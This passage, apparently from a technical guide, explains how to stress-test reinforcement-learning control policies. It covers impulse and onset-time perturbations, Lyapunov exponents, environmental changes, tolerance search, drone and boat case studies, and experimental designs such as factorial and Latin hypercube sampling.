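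Bisection finds such an edge in few trials. The tester picks one amplitude that passes and one that fails, tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, then repeats. Seven trials narrow an interval of 10 to less than 0.1. The method assumes that a larger push is always worse, which need not hold for a neural policy. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, start many simulations at random positions and count how many end in each place. Under a given policy, the system may settle in several places, including "trap" states away from the goal, and they restart the simulation from each suspected trap to see how often the system escapes. A medium push might move the system into a trap that a larger push would carry it past. A coarse sweep over all amplitudes before the bisection guards against this.

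*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) describes the second "AI Olympics" robotics competition, where someone disturbed a real double pendulum with a stick. The third competition, according to *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (2025), calls for a controller that can stabilise the pendulum from any starting point, so its region of recovery must cover every configuration.

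### Onset time as a factor

An impulse adds to whatever state the system is in when it arrives. In the limited-motor loop, a push of 4.5 is harmless at $x = 0$. If ordinary noise has moved the state to 0.6, the same push takes it to 5.1 and the system fails, whereas at −0.6 it recovers easily. For a stuck sensor, the time of onset also determines the value at which the reading freezes. Other systems change more over an episode. A walking robot is sometimes on one leg, and an emergency-descent controller has less height left to recover late in the descent.

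A late onset can also hide a failure. The deviation takes 22 steps to grow from 5.1 past 10. If the episode ends in failure only at 10, a push 15 steps before the time limit therefore counts as a success. The tester should leave a full recovery window after the latest onset, lengthening the episode if necessary.

Onset should therefore be a factor, with at least an early, a middle and a late level, or with one level for each phase of the task. It is sometimes better to define onset by the state of the system than by clock time. Chalmers' *cloudpendulumclient.disturbance*, the software documentation for a pendulum test-bed, describes an extra torque that starts at a set time and lasts for a set duration, and another that starts only after the pendulum has stayed near a goal position for a chosen number of seconds. The second kind always hits a balanced pendulum, while the first may hit one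 that is still swinging up if the policy is slow.

Onset times can also be random. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025), a frozen policy controlled a real particle accelerator overnight while small random kicks occasionally changed the actuator settings. This resembles normal operation, but a few kicks may all miss the moment when the system is most vulnerable.

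### Four algorithms and five signals on the cart-pole

The 2022 cart-pole study by Glossop and colleagues is still a useful example because it tested impulses alongside other signal shapes in all three channels. It compared PPO and SAC with two methods designed for robustness, RAP and its predecessor RARL, which trains the policy against a single adversary. The training environment had no other disturbances. Each test condition ran for 25 episodes of at most 250 steps, all from the same starting state.

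The step signal switched on two steps into the episode and stayed on. The impulse also began two steps in but lasted only two steps. The sawtooth and triangle waves repeated throughout the episode. For each signal, the amplitude rose from levels most policies tolerated to levels at which all failed.

| Signal | Taps on the pole | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | steady decline | small loss | small loss |
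| Step | large loss at low amplitudes | PPO almost ideal up to 5 newtons | steep drop once control is lost |
| Impulse | sharp drop | sharp drop | hardly any effect, even at very high values |
| Sawtooth | low robustness | PPO loses little, SAC more | quick fall to zero |
| Triangle | slightly worse than sawtooth | slightly worse than sawtooth | falls to zero even earlier |

The impulse results contradict the study's main conclusion that policies cope best with action disturbances. A brief error in the observations was nearly harmless, but a brief error in the actions or a tap on the pole could make the policy lose control.

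Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, a longer account of the experiments, suggests that observation impulses do little because they last only two steps. But the action impulses were just as short, so duration alone does not explain why observation impulses do less damage. The motor limit may also matter. The policy can respond to a wrong reading with at most full force for two steps, so beyond some amplitude a larger reading error does no further damage, whereas an impulse added after the policy is not capped in this way.

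Amplitudes in newtons and radians can't be compared directly, and even those within the action channel must be compared with care. One of Glossop's demonstrations uses an action impulse of 110, more than twenty times the step that PPO could withstand, so a "sharp drop" for impulses occurs at forces much larger than those in the step test. A fairer comparison would express each amplitude as a multiple of the largest fault the real sensor or motor is likely to produce.

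The fixed onset is a more serious limitation. Every impulse came two steps into an episode, when the policy had barely begun to correct the starting position, so the system was in nearly the same state each time. If the policies also acted without randomness, the 25 episodes for a given impulse were identical and provided no more information than one. A policy that survived these impulses might still fail if the same impulse came when the cart was moving fast or was close to the end of the track.

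The scoring is another reason to put little trust in the rankings of the four algorithms. Each time step earned a value between 0 and 1, and the study divided the total by the length of the episode. A policy that stays near the goal for ten steps at 0.9 and then drops the pole therefore scores higher than one that keeps it up for 250 steps at 0.8. Glossop reports that this effect helped SAC under large steps, where it failed quickly but still scored higher than the others. The two accounts also differ on RARL, which handles larger action impulses than RAP in one and is grouped with RAP as the weaker pair in the other.

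There is little later evidence. Javeed and López Jiménez applied a constant simulated wind to a drone policy and found, as Glossop and colleagues had, that training with disturbances did not clearly improve robustness. Their rewards sometimes rose with the wind. They suggest that a horizontal wind tilted the drone so that it reached its target sooner, whereas a vertical wind reduced the reward. This is a reason to test each direction separately and to check any surprising gain against the recorded path. Neither study varied when its disturbances began.

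### When a tiny perturbation keeps growing

Impulse tests use large errors. At the other extreme, a tester can change the state once by a minute amount and watch whether the difference fades. The Lyapunov exponent measures this. If $s_t$ and $\hat{s}_t$ are two runs that start almost identically, then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\lVert s_t-\hat{s}_t\rVert}{\lVert s_0-\hat{s}_0\rVert}$$

for a vanishingly small initial gap and a long time $t$. In the scalar loop, every gap shrinks by $1-k$ per step, so $\lambda = \ln(1-k)$, or −0.69 for $k = 0.5$. A positive exponent means that the gap grows exponentially. If the gap grows but the motion stays within a bounded region, the system is chaotic.

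Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed these exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 (an algorithm that learns a model of the task) three times per task. From a starting state, they created one perturbation of size $10^{-4}$ for each state variable and followed the perturbations for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they recorded the growth, shrank the perturbations back to a small size and made them perpendicular again. Shrinking the perturbations kept them from soon reaching the size of the whole motion, where they would stop growing, and making them perpendicular kept them from all lining up with the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the results over 20 starting states and took the largest exponent.

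With no control, the exponent was zero on every task, so the growth came from the policies. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the simple tasks, including both cart-pole tasks. Every algorithm had a positive exponent on all four tasks with simulated walkers and runners. In one test, Young and Pugeault changed the torso angle of a walker controlled by SAC by 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably.

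A policy can have a positive exponent and still earn a high return. Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of 1,000 at balancing the cart-pole with an exponent of 0.025, because the cart moved unpredictably but stayed in a region where rewards are high. Young and Pugeault therefore computed a separate exponent for the reward, which was negative on the simple tasks and positive on the walkers and runners. On the walkers and runners, a single small perturbation could take away a large part of the policy's return, even though its average return was good.

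A negative exponent also does not guarantee recovery from an impulse. The limited-motor loop has an exponent of −0.69 at its target and still fails after a push of 5.1. At exactly $x = 5$, its exponent is $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$, although the loop is not chaotic. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) warns that an unstable resting point like this one can produce a positive exponent by itself.

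A positive exponent makes runs harder to repeat. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the exponent $\lambda$ was 0.161. If this is taken as a rate per step, a gap of $10^{-4}$ would grow to 1 in about 57 steps, and a sensor ten times as accurate would delay this by only 14 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses $1/\lambda$, here about six steps, as the horizon of useful prediction, but that horizon also depends on the initial error and the tolerance. Even a rounding difference of $10^{-16}$, which can arise between two processors, would reach 1 in about 230 steps.

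Saving the random seed may therefore not be enough to replay a failure. The tester should also store the states at full precision and record the software and hardware. After a few hundred steps, a disturbed run and its undisturbed counterpart would differ even without the impulse. The tester can measure this difference with a control run perturbed by $10^{-4}$, and should attribute a peak deviation to the impulse only if it clearly exceeds the control's.

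Training can lower the exponents, but the benefit for noise tolerance is less clear, so the exponent is a poor substitute for a noise test. Young and Pugeault added a penalty for diverging predictions to Dreamer V3, and the resulting policies performed better under observation noise on four of six tasks. The exponent fell furthest on the task of standing still, from 0.169 to 0.065, but performance under noise stayed about the same. On cart-pole swing-up, the exponent rose slightly, yet performance under noise improved.

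Their follow-up, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), traces part of the problem to rewards that leave some state variables free. The reward for the simulated humanoid's walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so it doesn't push the policy to control the rest of the motion precisely. Fine-tuning policies to follow one successful trajectory cut SAC's exponent on this task from 0.192 to 0.003. PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and on one walking task its exponent rose. An exponent means little without the return, because policies that barely perform the task can look very stable. PPO's exponent on the humanoid's walk was only 0.012 before fine-tuning, but its return was 28, against 920 for SAC.

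An average over 20 starting states can also hide a few dangerous ones. Nasir and Zenati instead compute an exponent over a fixed number of steps $T$ for every point on a grid of starting states. Narrow ridges of high values mark the boundaries where neighbouring starts lead to different outcomes. If the exponent never exceeds $\sigma$ in a convex region, two starts in that region a distance $\delta$ apart end at most $e^{\sigma T}\delta$ apart. But this must be true of the whole region, not just the grid points, and a grid can miss a narrow ridge. Ten points per variable give 100 starting states for a system with two variables and $10^{18}$ for the walker, which has 18, so testers can only sample the starting states of larger systems.

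## Changes in starting conditions and in the environment

Environment tests keep the readings and commands accurate and change the starting conditions, physical parameters, outside forces or scene instead.

### What to vary and how far

To test starting conditions, the tester sets the state before the first step. The values must be physically possible together. If a walking robot starts with one foot below the floor, the simulator's contact forces throw it into the air, and the result doesn't show how well the policy works.

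Physical parameters such as mass, friction and gravity usually stay fixed during an episode and change between episodes. Some of them have to change together. A pole with twice the length and the same mass has four times the moment of inertia about its hinge, so a tester who edits the length should check that the simulator updates the inertia too.

Testers need to specify the direction of wind and other outside forces and how they vary over time, as well as their strength. A steady wind acts much like a constant action error, and testers can model gusts with the correlated noise used earlier for drifting sensors. Scene changes, such as new obstacles, often have no natural scale, so testers use categories. *NavRL++* (2026), a study of robot navigation, uses low, medium and high obstacle density.

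For each factor, the tester should find the range covered in training and the range expected in operation, then test beyond both. The training range is in the training configuration, and the operating range comes from weather records, payload limits or measurements. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) tested a policy that steers a small boat towards floating waste. Training varied thruster strength by up to 10%, and the tests removed 10%, 30% or 50% of one thruster's command. The camera's detection errors stayed within 10 pixels in the field, and the tests used errors of 5, 25 and 50 pixels. Failure at 10% thrust loss would have meant that the policy could not handle the conditions it was trained on, and failure at 5 pixels would have meant that it was unfit for normal use.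 Failure at 50 pixels would only have shown where the policy's limit was, because errors that large did not occur in the field.

The effects of factors that always rise together are hard to separate. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), success fell from 98.9% in the lightest winds to 68.1% in the strongest. But a single weather level scaled several disturbances at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to mean wind speed alone. Varying each factor independently avoids this problem but makes the tests less realistic. Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* that real disturbances are often correlated in space and time, which independent draws cannot reproduce. A tester can vary factors independently to find causes and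 add a few recorded or realistic weather patterns as a check.

### A false altitude and a true one

Suppose a vehicle must descend from 3,500 metres to 1,000 metres within 60 seconds, and its maximum descent rate is 50 metres per second. It needs at least 50 seconds. If the altimeter reads 1,000 metres too high, the policy may descend too far. The physics and the reward are unchanged, however, and a controller that knew the true altitude could still finish in time. If the vehicle actually starts at 4,500 metres, it needs at least 70 seconds, so no controller can meet the deadline.

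The limited-motor loop from the previous section is a numerical example of this difference. Its deviation grows by 20% per step, and the motor can correct it by at most 1.

| True start | Sensor reading | First correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | returns to within 0.5 in three steps |
| 2 | 6 (always 4 too high) | 1 | overshoots the target and passes −5 after eight steps, so it never recovers |
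| 6 | 6 | 1 | grows without limit under any controller |

The policy makes the same first correction whether a reading of 6 is true or false. If the reading is false, the policy fails at a task it can do, whereas if it is true, even full force at every step would not be enough.

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2022) plan tests for an aerospace vehicle's emergency descent. They class different starting conditions as changes in the environment, and tolerance errors and impulses as changes in the state or action space. A test that changes the environment can differ by a single line of code from one that changes the policy's input. Adding 1,000 metres to the simulator's state moves the vehicle, while adding it to the policy's input only gives the policy a wrong position. Some simulators compute the reward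 from the observation, so a tester who changes the input should check that the reward still uses the true state.

Because a longer trip naturally takes more time and energy, Batista and colleagues divide both by the straight-line distance to the goal.

### Ruling out impossible tasks

A failure that no controller could have avoided is not evidence against the policy, and such failures can be common. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorted the failures of a simulated self-driving planner into avoidable and unavoidable ones. In one set of simulations, 28 of 100 failures in a right-turn scene and 11 of 23 in a crossing scene were unavoidable. With more diverse simulated behaviours, the figures were 15 of 153 and 80 of 235, respectively.

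The usual way to check whether a task was possible is to run a reference controller, such as a conventional one, under the same conditions. If it succeeds, the task is possible and the policy is at fault for failing. If it also fails, the task may be impossible or the reference may be weak. An optimal solution is a stronger reference. Raz and colleagues compare their policy with a trajectory from optimal control, which computes the best possible path for a known model. But such a trajectory can use information that no controller would have in flight, such as when the next gust will come. For a fair comparison, the reference should receive the same readings as the policy, including any false ones.

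*Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, includes a check that needs no reference. It looks for starting states that the policy handles, makes them easier, and reports a bug if the policy then fails. On the cart-pole, "easier" meant a smaller initial lean, and the search found over 100 bugs. But the tester has to be sure that the new state is easier. If the pole leans right and is swinging left, a smaller lean to the right gives the policy less time to catch it.

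### The smallest deviation that breaks a requirement

Testing at fixed levels shows whether the policy passes at those levels. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, look instead for the smallest change in conditions that makes a policy break a requirement. They define tolerance in these steps:

1. Write the conditions as a list of numbers $\delta$, with nominal values $\delta_0$. For the cart-pole, these are the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, and the force of a push.
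2. State the required property $\phi$ in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time. For a simulated car on a track, it is $\Box(|y| < C_1 \wedge |v| < C_2)$: the sideways position $y$ and the speed $v$ must always stay within their limits.
3. Give each episode a margin $\rho$, which is negative if the episode violates the property. If a signal must always stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, the margin is 2.
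4. The policy tolerates $\delta$ if $\rho \ge 0$ in every episode that can occur under $\delta$, however unlikely.
5. The policy's tolerance is the largest set of deviations in which it tolerates every member.

Nobody can compute this set for a neural policy in a random simulator, because there are too many possible episodes and the set can have any shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the nearest violation:

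$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta - \delta_0 \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_{\text{episodes}} \rho < 0.$$

The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer looks for the worst episode under that deviation. Both use CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly draws new candidates around the best ones so far. Each run was limited to 100 deviations and 100 simulations per deviation. In one version, the upper layer also uses the similarity between the worst path under a deviation and the worst path under nominal conditions, since a low similarity suggests that a violation is near. The baselines were existing search tools, which vary the deviation and the episode together in a single layer of 10,000 simulations.

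Zhang and colleagues ran each search three times on six simulated systems. The table gives the distance, in scaled parameters, from nominal conditions to the nearest violation found.

| System | Single layer | Two layers | Two layers with path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
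| Car on a straight track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Each figure shows that a violation exists at that distance, but a closer one may exist. On cruise control, for example, the search with path similarity stopped at 0.138, although the simpler version found a violation at 0.110. On the lunar lander, whose parameters are wind, turbulence and gravity, the single-layer search found no violation even though one lay very close to nominal conditions. A tester who ran only that search might have called the policy safe.

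The distances are not a valid basis for ranking the six systems, because each one depends on how wide a range the tester chose. Doubling the width of every range would halve the distance to the same violation. If the tester scales each parameter by its expected operating range, a short distance means that a realistic change can cause a failure.

The definition is also strict, since one failure in a million episodes counts as much as constant failure. After the search, the tester can run ordinary random episodes at the violating deviation to learn how often the policy fails there. Repeating the search on a conventional controller also helps. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which describes an earlier form of the benchmark, provides conventional and trained controllers for the same systems for this purpose.

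### Hazard analysis of a delivery drone

Zhang and colleagues start from a known list of parameters, whereas *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) starts from the accidents to prevent. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. In ordinary STPA, analysts draw the system's control structure and ask how each control action could cause harm by being missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or wrong in size or duration. A neural policy has no separate modules to draw, so in RL-STPA analysts divide the mission into phases and ask these questions about each phase.

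The example is a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second, and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The mission has three phases: take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained one PPO policy on the whole mission for 20 million steps and then tested it phase by phase. The method has these perturbation ranges:

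| Where | Perturbation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | blocked field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuators | response lag | 0 to 5 time steps |
| Actuators | Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.5 |
| Environment | wind | 0 to 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second) |
| Environment | fog density | 0 to 1 |
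| Environment | moving obstacles | no range given |

RL-STPA covers these ranges by grid search, which tries every combination of chosen levels. With eight factors, even three levels each would make 6,561 combinations. To reduce the number of tests, the method calls for importance sampling, which runs more tests where failures are likely and then corrects for the imbalance. If $p(\delta)$ is how often condition $\delta$ occurs in operation and $q(\delta)$ is how often it occurs in the test, each failure counts with weight $p(\delta)/q(\delta)$. For example, if strong wind blows 2% of the time but is present in half the tests, each failure in strong wind counts as 0.04 of a failure. However, Senczyszyn and colleagues give no sampling distribution or weights, and their results cover only wind and obstacles in the avoidance phase.

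In that phase, the drone starts on one side of an obstacle and must reach a target on the other. Each condition ran for 20 episodes.

| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Success rate | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% | 20 |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% | 19 |
| One tree | 9 | 55% | 11 |
| One tree | 18 | 40% | 8 |
| Cluster of three trees | 0 | 90% | 18 |

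The difference between 100% and 95% is a single failed episode, so confidence limits matter here. The drop to 55% is much clearer, and the limit probably lies between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, where there were no tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They did not report a test of the tree cluster in wind, so the combined effect is unknown.

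An earlier presentation by the same group, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), gives the same results of 100%, 90% and 55% but differs from the paper in two descriptions. The slides label the 55% result "heavy wind", whereas the paper classifies 9 metres per second as medium wind and gives 40% for heavy wind. The slides also state that the drone kept its minimum separation in the baseline test, whereas the paper reports that it came too close to the tree even in that test, though it did not crash.

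According to the slides, success rose from 55% to 95% once training included wind. The paper omits the retraining results for lack of space, so the slides are the only source for this figure, and they do not give the number of episodes. The paper describes a plan to train for 3 million further steps at each wind level and add a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. If the 95% comes from this plan, the wind training and the penalty may both have contributed. The earlier results at other wind speeds and with the tree cluster do not apply to the retrained policy.

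The evidence does not support the paper's conclusion that the original policy is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if obstacles do not vary in size. The policy broke the 0.25-metre rule even without wind, and the paper reports no results for the other two phases. The test in heavy wind, at the upper end of the range, may have been unfair to the policy because the wind is faster than the drone's speed limit. If that limit applies to speed through the air, no controller could fly straight into the wind. A reference controller would have shown how many of the 12 failures in heavy wind were avoidable.

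### Simulated and measured sensitivity on a boat

All the drone results come from simulation, but a study of a small research catamaran provides some evidence on whether such results carry over to hardware. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) compared a PPO policy with model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead using a model of the boat. In simulation, they moved the centre of mass by up to 12.5 centimetres, slightly beyond the 10 centimetres used in training, and changed the drag on turning. They tested each setting with 399 combinations of goal and starting speed. The policy succeeded in nearly all of them, while MPC's success rate fell sharply as the centre of mass moved.

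On the water, the team attached a 4-kilogram weight about 38 centimetres to the right of centre and towed a net of water bottles off-centre. By simple arithmetic, the weight moves the centre of mass by about 4 centimetres, well within the training range. The policy still steered fairly straight, as it had in simulation, while MPC drifted. The policy's time per metre rose by 14% and its energy by 27%, compared with 15% and 9% for MPC. The policy's energy use was therefore more sensitive to the disturbances, but it was still slightly lower than MPC's in the disturbed runs.

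When a goal was close and well to one side, the boat had to turn on the spot, and the policy overshot far more on the water than in simulation. MPC reached such goals by turning slowly or reversing, so the task was possible. The team used an oscilloscope to trace the extra overshoot to a microcontroller that limited how fast motor commands could change. The simulator did not include this limit, which made a switch from full reverse to full forward take about two seconds.

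In the 2026 follow-up, Batista and colleagues added the limit to the simulator and ran 14 conditions with 15 goals each, once in simulation and once on the water. A trial counted as a success if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the goal on its first approach. A policy trained without the limit reached 14 of 15 goals in simulation and 11 on the water. The policy trained with the limit reached every goal in both settings, except for one miss on the water when thrust on one side was cut by half.

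Success rates this high leave little to compare, but energy use shows where the simulation was accurate. These are the increases over the undisturbed runs for the policy trained with the limit:

| Change | Energy in simulation | Energy on the water |
|---|---|---|
| One thruster loses 10% | +6% | +6% |
| One thruster loses 50% | +60% | +61% |
| Camera noise of 50 pixels | 0% | +2% |
| Payload 10 cm off-centre | +9% | +25% |
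| Payload 20 cm off-centre | +20% | +28% |

The thruster results matched closely because the loss was a line of software that scaled the command in the same way in simulation and on the water. The payload was a real object on the water, but in simulation it was a set of estimated values for mass, balance and drag, which did not match the object well. A 5.2-kilogram load placed 10 centimetres off-centre moves the boat's centre of mass by little more than 1 centimetre, but the simulation, as described, moved it by 10.

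These results come from one boat and one trained policy, with 15 trials per condition. They suggest that testers with limited hardware time should use it to test changes in the physics, such as payload and drag, because errors inserted in software will mostly have the same effect on hardware as in simulation.

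## Choosing which combinations of perturbations to test

Seven perturbations with two levels each make $2^7 = 128$ test conditions. At 15 trials per condition, the number Batista and colleagues ran on their boat, that is 1,920 trials. A simulator can run these quickly, but a crew on the water can't. Three levels each would make $3^7 = 2{,}187$ conditions, which is a lot even in simulation. An experimental design is a plan for picking a smaller set of combinations. Smaller designs leave some effects unmeasured or mixed with others, so the tester should know which ones before choosing a design.

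### One factor at a time

The most obvious plan is to change one factor at a time from nominal conditions, resetting each before changing the next. Seven factors then need only eight conditions, and the results are easy to interpret because each perturbed run differs from the nominal run in only one factor. But the plan gives no information about interactions, because it never combines perturbations.

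*A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments* (Telford, 2007) gives an example from simulated missile defence, where the response is the share of incoming threats stopped. In its fitted equation, with all other factors at their middle levels, improving factor 6 raises this share by 5.2 percentage points when factor 9 is low, but by only 0.8 points when factor 9 is high. A one-at-a-time test that starts with both factors low would measure gains of 5.2 and 9.2 points, which add up to 14.4, but the equation gives a gain of 10.0 for improving both. With perturbations, the dangerous case is two errors that amplify each other, because adding their separate effects then understates the damage.

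### Eight conditions for a cart-pole policy

A full factorial design runs every combination of levels. For a frozen cart-pole policy, the tester might choose three factors:

- A is action noise: either none or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the push.
- B is observation noise: either none or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one degree on the angle reading.
- C is pole length: either nominal or 1.5 times nominal.

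Writing − for the low level and + for the high level gives $2^3 = 8$ conditions.

| Condition | A | B | C | Perturbations present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | none |
| 2 | + | − | − | action noise |
| 3 | − | + | − | observation noise |
| 4 | + | + | − | both kinds of noise |
| 5 | − | − | + | longer pole |
| 6 | + | − | + | action noise, longer pole |
| 7 | − | + | + | observation noise, longer pole |
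| 8 | + | + | + | all three |

The tester runs 100 episodes in each condition, 800 in total, and records the pole's maximum lean and whether the pole stays up for all 500 steps. A one-at-a-time plan would contain only conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5.

The factorial plan also uses its episodes more efficiently. To estimate the main effect of action noise, the tester compares the average of conditions 2, 4, 6 and 8 with the average of 1, 3, 5 and 7. All 800 episodes contribute to this comparison, and all 800 contribute again to the effects of B and C. If a single episode's response has variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $N$ independent episodes in total, the variance of each estimated main effect is

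$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

A one-at-a-time plan with $k$ factors divides $N$ episodes equally among $k+1$ conditions and estimates each effect by comparing only two of them, so each estimate has a variance of $2(k+1)\sigma^2/N$. This is twice as large for three factors, and four times as large for seven, as the $4\sigma^2/N$ from a balanced two-level factorial design with the same number of episodes.

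A factorial plan can be uninformative if its levels are too severe. With seven factors, the average condition has three or four perturbations at their high levels. A policy that tolerates each one alone may fail in nearly all of these conditions, which makes the effects impossible to separate. Telford advises setting the levels far enough apart to expect a difference in the response, but within the likely operating range. A short pilot run with every factor at its high level shows whether the policy ever succeeds there.

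### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the full plan. For example, a tester might run four of the eight combinations of wind, a heavy payload and a sensor delay on a drone. Suppose the delay is harmless, and the drone fails in 40% of episodes when wind and payload occur together but never otherwise. The four conditions would then give these results:

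| Wind | Payload | Delay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | 100% |
| − | + | − | 100% |
| − | − | + | 100% |
| + | + | + | 60% |

The average success rate is 80% with the delay and 100% without it, so the delay appears to lower success by 20 percentage points even though it does nothing. In every row, the sign for delay is the product of the signs for wind and payload, so an effect of the delay and an interaction between wind and payload would produce the same pattern. Statisticians call such effects aliases. The tester can estimate only their sum from these four conditions, even with more episodes, and has to run some of the missing combinations to separate them.

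The resolution of a design, written as a Roman numeral, indicates how serious its aliasing is. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions, as in the drone example. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with two-factor interactions, but these interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, all main effects and two-factor interactions can be estimated separately if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

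For seven factors, 16 conditions are enough for resolution IV. The tester writes out all 16 combinations of factors A to D, then sets the other three factors by multiplying signs: $E = ABC$, $F = BCD$ and $G = ACD$. The 21 two-factor interactions fall into seven groups of three aliases. For example, the interaction $AB$ is aliased with $CE$ and $FG$. If this group shows a large effect, the tester needs further runs to find which pair is responsible.

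In *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) recommend covering arrays for finding failures caused by particular combinations of factor levels. The tester chooses the array's strength. At strength two, every combination of levels of any two factors appears in at least one test. Six tests are enough for seven two-level factors. If one pair of levels always causes a failure, at least one test will trigger it. But as Lanus and colleagues point out, the result may not identify the cause, because each test contains many pairs. Detecting an intermittent failure also requires repeated episodes.

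### Measuring curvature

Testing each factor at two levels can show that it matters but not where between those levels the response changes. To help locate the change, a central composite design adds a centre point to the corners of a factorial plan, plus two points per factor with all other factors at their middle values. For seven factors, a 64-condition fraction of the factorial plan, the 14 additional points and the centre make 79 conditions, enough to fit a quadratic equation with all two-factor interactions.

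In some versions, the extra points lie outside the tested range, where a perturbation may be impossible. With three factors, the usual distance from the center is 1.68 times the half-width of the range. If the standard deviation of the noise runs from 0 to 0.1, the lower point would be at −0.034, but a standard deviation cannot be negative. In such cases, the tester should put the extra points at the ends of the range instead.

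A quadratic also fits a sudden failure badly. The limited-motor loop described earlier recovers from every push below 5 and from none above it, and a parabola can't reproduce that jump. Peak deviation or recovery time is often a better response to fit than success rate, at least where the policy still recovers.

The choices for seven factors compare as follows:

| Design | Conditions | What it can estimate | Main limitation |
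|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 8 | each effect near nominal conditions | no interactions |
| Fraction, resolution III | 8 | main effects, if interactions are negligible | main effects mixed with two-factor interactions |
| Fraction, resolution IV | 16 | main effects | two-factor interactions mixed with each other |
| Fraction, resolution V | 64 | main effects and all 21 two-factor interactions | no curvature |
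| Central composite | 79 | the same, plus curvature | poor fit to sudden failures |
| Full factorial | 128 | all effects and interactions between the two levels | no curvature |
| Latin hypercube | any number | average response over the ranges | effects harder to separate |

The eight-condition fraction requires no more testing than the one-at-a-time plan and estimates main effects more precisely, but MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* warns that using so few conditions mixes these effects with two-factor interactions. If a policy's perturbations are likely to interact, starting with 16 conditions is safer.

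### Building a Latin hypercube sample

Factorial designs put most of their points at the ends of each range. Space-filling designs spread points through the interior, which suits a tester who expects performance to change sharply somewhere inside the range. The most common space-filling design is the Latin hypercube sample. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 1979, reprinted 2000) introduced it for slow simulations of reactor safety.

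To test a drone at five points, with wind from 0 to 10 metres per second and payload from 0 to 500 grams, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Cut each range into five equally probable intervals. If all values are equally likely, these are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10 metres per second for wind, and 0–100, 100–200, 200–300, 300–400 and 400–500 grams for payload.
2. Draw one random value from each interval. This might give winds of 1.3, 2.8, 5.1, 7.6 and 8.4, and payloads of 40, 170, 220, 390 and 450.
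3. Shuffle the payloads, for example into the order 220, 450, 40, 390, 170.
4. Pair the two lists in order.

| Point | Wind (metres per second) | Payload (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 220 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 450 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 40 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 390 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 170 |

Dividing each of the two ranges into five intervals gives a grid of 25 cells, and the sample uses five of them, one in each row and one in each column. A third factor would require another shuffled list but no more points. If some winds are more common than others, the intervals are narrower around the common values so that each interval still has a probability of one fifth.

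### When a Latin hypercube beats random sampling

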